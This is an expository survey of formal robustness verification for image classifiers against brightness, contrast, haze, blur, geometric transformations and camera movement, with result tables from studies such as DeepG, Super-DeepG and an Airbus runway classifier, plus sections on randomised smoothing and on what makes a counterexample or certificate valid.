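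The number of parameters also determines whether a verifier can split the set. It can cut a range of brightness shifts into 1,000 pieces and verify each one separately. Within a piece, every pixel varies over a thousandth of its original range, so few neurons are unstable and even loose bounds may be good enough. Splitting brightness and contrast into 100 pieces each takes 10,000 runs, which is still feasible for a fast method. Noise has far too many free values to split this way.

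### The added first layer

Verifiers take a network and a range for each of its inputs. To verify against changes in brightness and contrast, we can put a layer in front of the classifier. This layer takes the contrast factor α and the brightness shift b, and outputs the altered image. For an image with pixels 0.2 and 0.7, it computes 0.2α + b and 0.7α + b. The pixel values are now weights in the added layer, so the combined model is an ordinary network with two inputs. The proof still applies to the original classifier, because the added layer only produces the images to be checked.

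Kouvaros and Lomuscio used this construction with a mixed-integer program, so their method is complete. They tested it on an MNIST network with 1,481 nodes and 93% accuracy. With a limit of 200 seconds per image, the method decided all 100 images for most of the brightness and contrast ranges, taking about 1 to 10 seconds per image on average. But only 2 of the 100 images were robust even for the narrowest range, in which contrast apparently changed by at most 1% and brightness by at most 0.03. Such changes are barely visible and no later study found anything so extreme, so the result is probably due to something unusual in the network or the set-up.

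*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to more kinds of change and to faster, incomplete verifiers. Its tool, Semantify-NN, adds layers for hue, saturation and lightness, as well as for brightness and contrast with clipping. As a change of hue moves a colour around the colour wheel, its red, green and blue values rise, stay level or fall along straight lines, so a layer of ReLUs can reproduce the change exactly.

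They measured how much the added layer helps by comparing it with two simpler methods. One finds the largest change that any pixel could undergo and verifies an ℓ∞ ball of that radius. The other gives each pixel its own range but still lets the pixels move independently. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons. For each method, it gives the largest change for which the method could prove that the label stays the same, averaged over random test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class to rule out. The last column gives the average size of change at which a grid search found a counterexample.

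| Change | One ball | A range per pixel | Added layer | Added layer and splitting | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (scale of 0 to 6) | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

Every column uses the same network, so the differences come entirely from the proof method. For lightness, proofs with the added layer and splitting reach 0.244, and counterexamples begin at 0.263 on average, leaving only a small gap undecided. Judged by proofs that use a separate range for each pixel, the same network would seem to tolerate almost no change in lightness.

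Splitting helps because of a limit that Mohapatra and colleagues prove for verifiers based on linear relaxation. If one pass of such a verifier succeeds for a set of images, it has also proved the label for every weighted average of those images. For brightness and contrast without clipping, the set already contains these averages, so the verifier has nothing extra to prove. When the set is curved, as for hue and especially for rotation, the averages include images that the change cannot produce. Small pieces of a curve are nearly straight, so splitting removes most of these extra images.

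The method also works for bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across an image, like those an MRI scanner can cause. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a benchmark in which 16 numbers describe the bias field. The added layer turned these numbers into a CIFAR-10 image for a network with eight convolutional layers and about 45,000 nodes. Each tool had five minutes per image.

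### A runway classifier from Airbus

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of brightness, contrast and noise together. It verifies a prototype classifier from Airbus, which did not intend to use it on real aircraft. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and sorts pictures of what an aircraft might meet while taxiing into aircraft, vehicle, person and no object. The pictures are greyscale crops from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years, each centred on an object and reduced from 224 × 224 pixels to 32 × 32. The network labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%.

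For brightness, Elboher and colleagues kept the original pixels as inputs and added one input b, connected to every pixel with a weight of 1. Fixing the pixels at the values of a test image checks brightness alone, while letting each one vary by ε checks brightness and noise combined. For contrast, they scaled the pixels around a grey level of 0.2585. If both the pixels and the contrast factor could vary, the network would have to multiply two unknowns, which most verifiers do not support. They therefore built a separate network for each image, with its pixel values fixed, and could not combine contrast with noise.

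The tests covered noise of up to 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, brightness shifts of up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and every combination of the two. The verifier Marabou had 22,500 seconds (just over six hours) for each query and 80 hours in total for each image. It finished within the 80 hours for 1,097 of the 1,145 images. The table shows how many of those images it proved robust for some of the combinations.

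| Noise up to | No brightness shift | Brightness ±0.1 | Brightness ±0.3 | Brightness ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 1,013 | 958 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 194 | 100 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Certified accuracy over all 1,342 test images is at least 71% for brightness shifts of up to 0.5 and about 18% for noise of up to 0.05.

The contrast factor could vary between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Marabou proved 1,103 of the 1,145 images robust at γ = 0.1, 839 at γ = 0.5 and 241 at γ = 0.9. It found counterexamples for nearly all the others and left at most three undecided at any value of γ.

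Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. Part of this difference was certain in advance, because the noise ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1. No network can therefore be robust on more images under the noise than under the shifts. Undecided images also exaggerate the difference. At noise of 0.05 there were 235 proofs and 325 counterexamples, leaving 537 images undecided, whereas Marabou decided every image for brightness alone.

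The counterexamples still support the conclusion. Noise of 0.05 produced 325 of them, while brightness shifts ten times as large produced only 139. Noise of 0.1 produced 829. These are worst cases, though, and random sensor noise is much less harmful.

The published brightness formula does not clip pixel values. The average grey level is near 0.26, so subtracting 0.5 makes a typical pixel negative. The 958 brightness proofs therefore cover some images that no camera could produce, but not the clipped images that would replace them.

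### Skipping queries that are already answered

Each image in this study required 29 queries for noise and brightness and nine for contrast. Elboher and colleagues avoided most of the verifier calls because a larger range contains every smaller one. A network that is robust to contrast changes of up to 0.5 is also robust to changes of up to 0.4, and any counterexample within 0.5 is also a counterexample for 0.6.

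For contrast, this allows a binary search. The verifier starts at γ = 0.5 for each image. If it proves the image robust there, the image is also robust at the four smaller values, and if it finds a counterexample, the image is also not robust at the four larger ones. The search then continues in the remaining half. The study made 3,915 verifier calls for 10,305 queries and deduced the other 62% of the answers.

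The method can step through a grid of noise and brightness levels, starting with the most noise and the smallest brightness shift. A counterexample also applies to every larger brightness shift at that noise level, so the method moves to less noise. A proof also applies to every smaller amount of noise at that brightness shift, so the method moves to a larger shift. If the verifier always reaches a decision, a grid of five noise levels and six brightness levels takes at most ten calls. Timeouts are less informative. Over all the images, the study made 13,231 calls and deduced 59% of the answers.

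### Haze

Haze fades an image towards a single colour C, usually white or grey. If the haze is equally thick everywhere, an image x becomes

(1 − t)x + tC,

where t = 0 leaves the image unaltered and t = 1 replaces it with solid colour. For a fixed image this is linear in t, so haze needs only one extra input, like brightness.

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied haze, contrast and blur to 32 × 32 colour images from CIFAR-10 and from a set of German speed-limit signs in seven classes. They trained six networks on each dataset, in pairs of increasing complexity. On unaltered images, accuracy ranged from 81.6% to 98.8% for the signs and from 47.5% to 85.2% for CIFAR-10.

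Most of their results come from testing rather than proof. They measured how accuracy fell as each change grew stronger and found that the best network depended on the change. The sign network that was most accurate on clear images was no longer the best once t rose above about 0.7, and its partner did better when they altered the contrast. They suggest that a vehicle that can measure haze could switch between networks.

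Paterson and colleagues attempted formal proofs only for haze. They used Marabou on 30 sign images and 30 CIFAR-10 images, and tested only the simplest networks, which were among the least accurate. Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5t)/(1 − t) followed by clipping, is not linear in t. Before clipping, however, it equals 0.5 + α(x − 0.5) with α = 1/(1 − t), which is linear in α. The added-layer method could therefore have handled contrast too.

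The proofs for the speed signs show that robustness to noise may be a poor predictor of robustness to haze. For one sign, two networks both failed at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.002, but one tolerated haze up to t = 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the network that withstood three times as much noise failed in thinner haze than the other.

For each of the 30 signs, Marabou and testing gave the same haze level for the first label change. On CIFAR-10, their results differed for a picture of a truck. Testing used binary search over individual haze levels and found the first failure at t = 0.365, where the network classified the truck as "bird". Marabou found a counterexample at t = 0.0723, where the network classified it as "automobile". The label was still wrong at 0.15 but correct again at 0.18.

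The search missed the earlier failure because it found the right label at t = 0.25 and then tested no thinner haze. A correct label at one level of haze doesn't guarantee correct labels at all lower levels. The binary search in the Airbus study is valid because it relies on proofs that cover the whole range from 0 up to the level being checked. Testing at closely spaced values makes missing a failure less likely, but a failure can always lie between two of them.

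### Blur and sharpening

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using a table of weights called a kernel. A box blur of width 3 gives a weight of 1/9 to each pixel in a 3 × 3 square, and motion blur gives equal weights to the pixels along a line. In the usual model of an out-of-focus lens, the weights follow a bell curve and depend nonlinearly on its width, which makes the width difficult to use as the input of an added layer.

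Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, avoid the difficulty by moving in a straight line from the sharp image to a fully blurred one. At strength s, each pixel becomes

(1 − s) × its sharp value + s × its blurred value.

At blur strength s, a pixel of 0.9 whose neighbourhood averages 0.3 becomes 0.9 − 0.6s. The added layer again has a single input, s. If the verifier's bounds are too loose, it splits the range of s.

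This method was applied to ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters, on 50 CIFAR-10 images that the network labelled correctly. The table shows the number of images proved robust. The verifier found a counterexample for each of the remaining images and never ran out of time.

| Kernel width | Strength up to | Box blur | Diagonal motion blur (45°) | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
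| 3 | 1 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 37 | 35 | 43 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 40 |

Each image took between about 75 seconds and five minutes on average. Brückner and Lomuscio found that the size and strength of the blur affected their proofs much more than the size of the network. Verifying a network with millions of parameters can be feasible if the perturbation set has only one dimension.

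An earlier method, published by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed in 2022, tries to cover every possible blur at once by letting each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran it on the same 50 ResNet18 images, it proved none of them robust, even for the smallest kernel, and the verifier found counterexamples for all of them. Many of these counterexamples are probably images that no blur could produce, because the method lets neighbouring pixels take unrelated values.

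The straight-line method has the opposite limitation. A proof for the whole range of s does not cover the intermediate blurs that a lens would produce, because the image halfway to a box blur of width 9 is a sharp picture overlaid with a very blurred one, which is different from a box blur of width 5. The direction of motion blur also affects how many cases the verifier can prove. On three MNIST networks with the widest kernel at full strength, it proved 36 of 45 cases at 90° and only 13 at 135°.

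### Choosing a range that matches the camera

Many of the ranges in these studies are round numbers, such as the brightness steps of 0.1 in the Airbus study. These ranges are convenient for comparing networks, but a proof is useful for safety only if its range includes the conditions the camera will operate in.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) bases perturbation ranges on driving conditions, though it tests driving models without formally verifying them. It multiplies pixel values by 0.4 and 1.6 to imitate the sudden changes in exposure when a car enters a tunnel or faces the sun. Its fog settings correspond to visibility of about 500 metres for light haze and 100 metres for dense fog.

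Visibility can be converted into the haze parameter t if we know how far away the object is. Meteorologists define it as the distance over which 5% of a beam of light gets through. An object at distance d, when the visibility is V, then has

t = 1 − 0.05^(d/V).

For a road sign 20 metres away, t is about 0.11 in the light haze and 0.45 in the dense fog. The speed sign that one DeepCert network began to mislabel at t = 0.225 would therefore be safe in the light haze but not in the dense fog. A single value of t also does not capture how distant objects in a real scene fade more than near ones.

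Noise is harder to match. *Lost in Fog* models ordinary sensor noise as random changes with a standard deviation of 10, or about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Among 3,072 such changes, the largest is typically about 0.14. An ℓ∞ ball would need roughly that radius to contain most samples of this noise, and at 0.15 the Airbus network had four proofs. The ball also contains noise patterns that would almost never occur by chance, so failing to certify it is weak evidence about how the network performs with an ordinary noisy camera.

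The closest match between a proof and a real sensor is in *veriFIRE*, where Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) worked with the company Elbit Systems to verify an airborne wildfire detector. Seen from far away, a new fire is smaller than one pixel, and the optics spread its heat signal over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The spread varies slightly between sensors. The manufacturer supplied a function that predicts the patch from the fire's position within the pixel and the sensor's blur, and laboratory measurements confirmed that the function's error was negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

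The verification query has four parameters: two for position, one for blur and one for the intensity of the fire. Manufacturing tolerances set the range of blur. The lowest intensity is one the detector had handled satisfactorily in simulations, and the sensor's limits set the highest. The goal is to prove that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of parameter values.

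The manufacturer's function is too complicated for current verifiers, so Refaeli and colleagues approximated it with a second neural network, which they placed in front of the detector as a learned version of the added layer. A proof applies to this approximation, and it carries over to the manufacturer's function only if the difference between the two is too small to change the result. They also verified a simpler, one-parameter property, that the score never falls below its starting value as a fire grows more intense. The verifiers settled each of those queries in under five minutes, but the four-parameter blur queries were substantially harder.

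## Certifying against rotation, scaling, shear and translation

Like a brightness shift, a rotation has a single parameter, its angle, but it moves the image relative to the pixel grid instead of changing each pixel in place. The new pixel values must be interpolated from the old ones, and they depend on the angle in a complicated way. Most methods therefore first bound each pixel's value over a range of angles, then pass those bounds to an ordinary verifier.

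### How a moved image gets its pixel values

A program that rotates an image goes through the pixels of the new image one by one. For each, it finds the point in the original image that lands there and reads off the value at that point. If we measure positions from the centre of the image, the new pixel at (x, y) takes its value from the following point:

| Change | Point in the original image |
|---|---|
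| Rotation by an angle θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Scaling by a factor λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shear by a factor m, which slants the picture | (x − my, y) |
| Translation by (v₁, v₂) | (x − v₁, y − v₂) |

This point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. The usual rule is bilinear interpolation. If the point is a fraction a of the way from the left column to the right one, and a fraction b of the way from the lower row to the upper one, its value is

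(1 − a)(1 − b)p₀₀ + a(1 − b)p₁₀ + (1 − a)b p₀₁ + ab p₁₁,

where the p's are the four pixel values. As the angle grows, a and b change with its sine and cosine. When the point crosses into the next square of four pixels, new p's replace the old ones, and the curve of the pixel's value can have a sharp corner there.

If a pixel lies 14 pixels to the right of the centre, at the edge of an MNIST digit, a 5° rotation moves its source point by 14 × 5 × π/180, or about 1.2 pixels, almost straight up or down. If the pixel is black and the next row in that direction is a white stroke one pixel wide, a rotation by θ gives the pixel a value of about 14 sin θ until it reaches 1, pure white, at about 4.1°. The value is 0.24 at 1° and 0.73 at 3°, and after the peak it falls back to 0.78 at 5°.

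The interval for this pixel is [0, 1], the full range from black to white. A box of such intervals lets every pixel near an edge take any value independently of the others. It includes images in which this pixel is black and its neighbour on the same stroke, 13 pixels from the centre, is white. No rotation produces one, because the two pixels have nearly the same value at every angle (0.73 and 0.68 at 3°). The rotated images form a single curve in the space of images, and the box around them contains much stronger noise than the ℓ∞ balls that verifiers usually handle.

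We can certify a classifier's prediction against whole-pixel translation by running the network on every shifted image. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, for example, produce only 25 images. A verifier is needed when the shift can also be a fraction of a pixel.

### DeepG: two lines for every pixel

If a verifier treats rotation as an extra layer in front of the network and bounds each sine, product and maximum separately, the errors build up at every operation. DeepG, the 2019 system that Balunović, Baader and colleagues describe in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead treats each pixel value as a single function of the rotation angle. It then looks for one straight line below this function and one above it.

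In their example, a pixel fades from nearly white to about 0.30 as the image turns through 45°. DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few random angles. The value is 0.98 at 0.1 radians, 0.97 at 0.2, 0.92 at 0.4, 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.7.

Next, it finds the line that stays below all these samples and is as close to them as possible on average. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard solvers handle exactly. Here the line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. It is not yet a valid lower bound, because at φ = 0 it gives 1.07 and no pixel can be brighter than 1.

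DeepG therefore must find how far the line can rise above the true curve between samples. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast this excess can change with the angle. If the excess is e at the midpoint of a range of width w, it is at most e + Lw/2 anywhere in that range. DeepG repeatedly splits the range with the highest upper bound until that bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest excess found. In the example, the excess is at most 0.10, so lowering the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ makes it valid at every angle. The upper line works the same way.

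DeepG bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the same angle. When the verifier works backwards from the margin to the pixels, it can replace each pixel with one of its bounds, and the effects of different pixels can cancel. For a wide range of angles, DeepG splits the range into pieces and repeats the procedure for each.

The results were much better than those from interval boxes. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that each method proved robust.

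| Test | Standard accuracy | Interval boxes | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to ±30° | 99.1% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, translation up to ±2 pixels each way | 99.1% | 0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±10° | 71.2% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±2° with shear up to ±2% | 68.5% | 0% | 54.2% |

These shares leave out misclassified images, so certified accuracy is lower, about 63% for the CIFAR-10 rotations. Balunović and colleagues also tried bounding each operation separately with linear bounds. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, this certified 14% of images, compared with 90% for DeepG and none for boxes.

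The results also depended on how the network was trained. An ordinary MNIST network was proven robust to two-pixel translations on only 12% of images. Training on randomly shifted digits raised this to 46.5%, and adding adversarial training against pixel noise raised it to 77%. Adversarial training alone reached only 20.2%. The combination probably works because the lines still admit some images that no translation produces, and these resemble shifted digits with a little noise.

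For a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG proved that 91.1% of the images the network classified correctly were robust to rotations of up to 2°, compared with 1.3% using boxes. Finding the lines took about 25 seconds per image, and the verifier took 528 seconds on average.

### Tighter bounds or smaller pieces

One line above and one below cannot closely follow a curve with a sharp peak, such as the brightness of the pixel that turned white at 4.1° and then darkened. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use two lines on each side in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. The upper bound at each angle is whichever of the two lines above the curve is lower, so the bound can also have a peak. Their method, PWL, fits the lines to sampled points and then corrects them, much as DeepG does.

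For a convolutional MNIST network and rotations of up to 10°, the extra lines raised the share of certified images from 20% to 48% when the range was not split. Splitting the range reduced the benefit, because a single line already fits a small piece of the curve well. On the CIFAR-10 test with rotation and shear, DeepG's published result was 54.2%. Single lines with a stronger verifier, based on mixed-integer programming, reached 65%, and the extra lines added only one percentage point.

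Batten and colleagues avoided splitting where they could, because each piece needs another run of a slow verifier. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, instead reduced the computation needed for each piece. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes the same kind of lines as DeepG without a linear-programming solver. The best line below the samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise raising it would bring it closer to all of them. Super-DeepG therefore uses a simple formula to find the best slope through each sample and keeps the best of these lines. To compute the correction, it cuts the range into equal parts and evaluates them all at once. A GPU can do both steps for every pixel in parallel.

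The next table compares the tools on 100 test images per network, using settings that guarantee Super-DeepG is at least as precise as DeepG. Percentages are out of all the images, and times are per image.

| Test | Standard accuracy | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% in 211 s | 98% in 0.40 s |
| MNIST, translation ±1 pixel | 99% | 98% in 461 s | 98% in 1.34 s |
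| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% in 2,390 s | 65% in 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% in 248 s | 75% in 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shear ±2% | 72% | 69% in 278 s | 69% in 0.71 s |

The largest speed-up is 526-fold, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a GPU. Using 10 samples per pixel instead of 1,000 cut the CIFAR-10 rotation time further, to 1.90 seconds, without losing any proofs.

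Splitting the rotation range into smaller pieces helped more than tightening the bounds. On the same network, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the MNIST images against rotations of up to 30° when it used 6° pieces, compared with 91% for PWL. With 1° pieces, it certified 98%, which is every image the network classified correctly, and took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 28.3 for PWL.

Small pieces are not enough for every method, however. FGV, a very fast tool from 2022, uses interval boxes on tiny pieces. On the CIFAR-10 network above, it certified at most 23%, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree, while Super-DeepG certified 65%. On a network trained specifically for FGV's proofs, both tools certified about 63% in roughly one second.

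Super-DeepG was also applied to a TinyImageNet network that had no geometric training. The network classified 59 of 100 images correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18% of the images against rotations of up to 5°, 36% against scaling of up to 2% and 48% against shear of up to 2%.

### A moving camera

The changes so far act on a flat picture. When a camera turns or moves, parts of the scene also grow or shrink depending on their distance. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend PWL to these changes of viewpoint. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. A pixel x columns from the centre then takes its value from column

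f tan(ψ + arctan(x/f)),

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The tangent stretches one side of the image and compresses the other, which no rotation, scaling or shear can do.

The mapping involves a division, and the pixel's position goes to infinity if the divisor reaches zero. This would invalidate the Lipschitz constant, but in these experiments it happens only at angles of 72° or more. If the camera changes position rather than only turning, the scene must also be flat and nothing may block the view.

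Durand and colleagues' implementation took 99 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image under 5° of ordinary rotation, while PWL took 910. At 20° the times were 531 and 891 seconds, and their bounds enclosed about 7% less area than PWL's. They also corrected an error in the PWL code, which had left the slope of the bounding line out of the Lipschitz constant. An omission like this can make the constant too small, and a false bound can then look valid.

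The experiments covered seven networks from the verification competition, with 100 images per network. The table shows the percentage of cases proved robust for a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers, the base CIFAR-10 network, and a binarised traffic-sign network.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning about the line of sight), 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
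| Pitch (tilting up or down), 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning sideways), 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll rotates the picture, and under the study's assumptions sideways movement shears it. Proofs succeeded more often for these two than for changes that alter the perspective. For yaw, the success rate also fell with depth, from 25% for the MNIST network with two hidden layers to 15% with four and 7% with six.

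Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks can be highly vulnerable to camera movement. The percentages support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests, because a proof can also fail on images that lie between the bounding lines but that no camera movement would produce. The study also did not split the ranges, although splitting had made a large difference for rotation. On the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 cases ran out of time.

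The result also depends on how the edges of the image are filled. When the camera turns, part of the new view lies outside the original picture, and the program has to fill it in. For CIFAR-10 with yaw of up to 2.5°, 34% of images could be certified when the gap was filled with black, and 42% when it was filled with a mirror image.

The study's practical example is a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether a runway is visible. Durand and colleagues trained it on LARD, a collection of landing-approach images, because the competition has no such network. They reduced every image to 32 × 32 pixels so that current verifiers could handle them. They labelled a runway "visible" if it covered more than 25 pixels and "invisible" if it covered less than one, and left out everything in between. The classifier, a small residual network, labelled 594 of 656 test images correctly. Its training included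 randomly rotated, shifted and distorted images, but no adversarial ones.

Only 16% of the tested images had proofs for camera movements of up to 10 cm, and 1% for turns of up to 1°. Even a proof would cover less than the pilot needs, because it applies to a small image warped by a program. That can differ from what a moved camera would produce by recording at full resolution and then reducing the image to 32 × 32.

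### Smooth local deformations

Heat haze or an imperfect lens can shift different parts of an image in different directions. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) describes such changes by a vector field, which gives every pixel its own displacement. No pixel may move by more than δ, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ. If γ = 0, every pixel has the same displacement, so the whole image is translated.

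If γ has no limit, each pixel moves independently. Interval boxes are then no longer loose for greyscale images, because every combination of values in the box comes from some deformation. The exact interval for each pixel is also easy to compute. If a pixel may move by up to δ horizontally and vertically, its brightest and darkest values occur at the corners of the regions it can reach within each square of four pixels.

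A limit on γ rules out many images in the box, but the verifier can use it only if it knows how pixel values depend on displacements. Ruoss and colleagues therefore bound each pixel by linear functions of its displacement, as DeepG does with the angle. In their example, a proof succeeds if the right pixel is always more than 0.125 brighter than the left one. The right pixel is at least 0.5 + 0.5w and the left at most 0.125 + 0.25v, where w and v are their horizontal displacements, each between −0.5 and 0.5. The difference, minus the required 0.125, is then at least

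0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

If w and v are independent, this can be as low as −0.125 and the proof fails. If they differ by at most 0.25, the lowest value is 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

The table shows the percentage of 100 images certified for displacements of up to 0.4 pixels. It compares DeepPoly, the fast linear relaxation, with mixed-integer programming on one small network for each dataset.

| Network and verifier | No limit on γ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.001 |
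|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepPoly | 6 | 40 | 77 |
| MNIST, mixed-integer | 89 | 91 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | 31 | 32 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed-integer | 38 | 46 | 69 |

The figures rise from left to right partly because smoother fields form a smaller set, so there is less to prove. The gap between the two verifiers in the first column is more informative, because one certified 6% of the images and the other 89% for the same MNIST network and the same deformations.

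These proofs cover only small displacements. On another MNIST network, the certification rate without a limit on γ fell to 5% for displacements of up to 0.9 pixels, even with mixed-integer programming. A 5° rotation moves the outer pixels of a digit by about 1.2 pixels, so Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods such as DeepG for rotations.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger images, but it certifies a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the class with the highest average probability. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class has probability at least p_A, and every other class has at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 length is below

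R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

For some changes, the classifier can take a more direct approach and average over random amounts of the change itself. This works for Gaussian blur, because blurring twice is the same as blurring once by a larger amount. It fails for rotation because, as Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, interpolation and rounding prevent image transformations from combining exactly. For example, rotating a picture twice by 15° gives a slightly different image from rotating it once by 30°.

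*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) handles rotation by adding noise to the pixels and checking many separate angles. If every rotated image lies within the certified radius R of a checked image, the classifier's answer holds for the whole range of angles. A Lipschitz constant bounds the distance between any rotated image and the nearest checked one. The method also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so that no corners appear or disappear as the image turns.

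With this method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% for rotations of up to 10° and 63.6% for rotations of up to 30°, compared with 62.5% and 10.6% for DeepG. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 30.4% for rotations of up to 30°, and its accuracy under attack was 37.8%. The comparison with DeepG is between whole systems, because the smoothed classifier and DeepG's network are different functions and were trained differently.

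DeepG's certificates are mathematical proofs about the network itself. Smoothing has to estimate p_A and p_B from random samples, so Li and colleagues accept a 0.1% chance of error in these estimates. Their certificate still covers every angle in the range, but it does not apply to the original network without the noise. It can also take far more computation. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 angles with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each, so a single image could require 5.6 million runs of the network, though stopping as soon as the answer is clear avoids most of them.

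*GSmooth* (2022) calls the performance of deterministic methods on realistic datasets unsatisfactory. Super-DeepG has since narrowed the gap, but its 18% result is for 5° rotations on TinyImageNet, which is still far short of handling 30° rotations on ImageNet.

Smoothing can also certify against deformations described by vector fields. *DeformRS* (2021) reports certified accuracies of 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of two pixels. That radius limits the combined ℓ2 length of all the displacements rather than how far each pixel moves. Shifting a 28 × 28 digit image by one pixel produces displacements with a combined length of 28, so the certificate covers only deformations too slight to see.

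## What counterexamples show, and when a certificate is wrong

A counterexample is easy to check but can still be misread. The image may look ambiguous even to a person, and the wrong label the network gives it may be only one of several errors the network can make. Proofs are harder to check, and researchers have found that several leading verifiers produced false ones.

### What counts as a counterexample

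An image is a valid counterexample if it lies in the perturbation set and the real network gives it a wrong label. A verifier that uses a relaxation also finds points that fail one of these conditions. In the two-neuron network, linear relaxation gave a margin of −0.5 at x₁ = 1, but the network's actual margin there is 0.5. With rotation, the network may mislabel an image that fits between the bounding lines but that no rotation produces. We can rule this out by rotating the original photograph by the angle the verifier reports and running the network on the result.

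Verifiers treat pixel values as continuous, so a counterexample may no longer be misclassified after we save it as an 8-bit image, which moves each pixel by up to 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the classifier only receives 8-bit images, we should round the counterexample's pixels before checking it.

Even running the network can be inconclusive when two scores almost tie. Programs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so one gets a margin of 0.00001 and another gets −0.00001. In earlier years, the VNN-COMP organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a network can be robust on the original set but not on a slightly larger one. Two tools could then give opposite answers, each correct for the set it checked.

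In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly in the set, and ran the networks with one fixed version of the software. If an output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use its counterexample to reject another tool's proof. They acknowledge that fixing the version makes borderline results repeatable, but that these results still depend on the software.

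### Why a failed search proves nothing

Most searches for counterexamples use projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random image in the perturbation set and computes how each pixel affects the margin. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the edge of that range, and repeats. If the margin stays above zero, the search starts again from another random image.

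PGD can fail even on a tiny network. Suppose an "image" has a single input x between −1 and 1, and

margin = 1 − 200 × [ReLU(x − 0.79) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.80) + ReLU(x − 0.81)].

The margin is 1 everywhere except between x = 0.79 and x = 0.81, where it falls to −1 at x = 0.80. Outside that range the gradient is zero, so PGD stays where it started. Only 1% of random starts land inside the range, and there is a 37% chance that 100 starts all miss it. If ten inputs each had to fall in a range this narrow, only one random start in 10²⁰ would land in all ten ranges.

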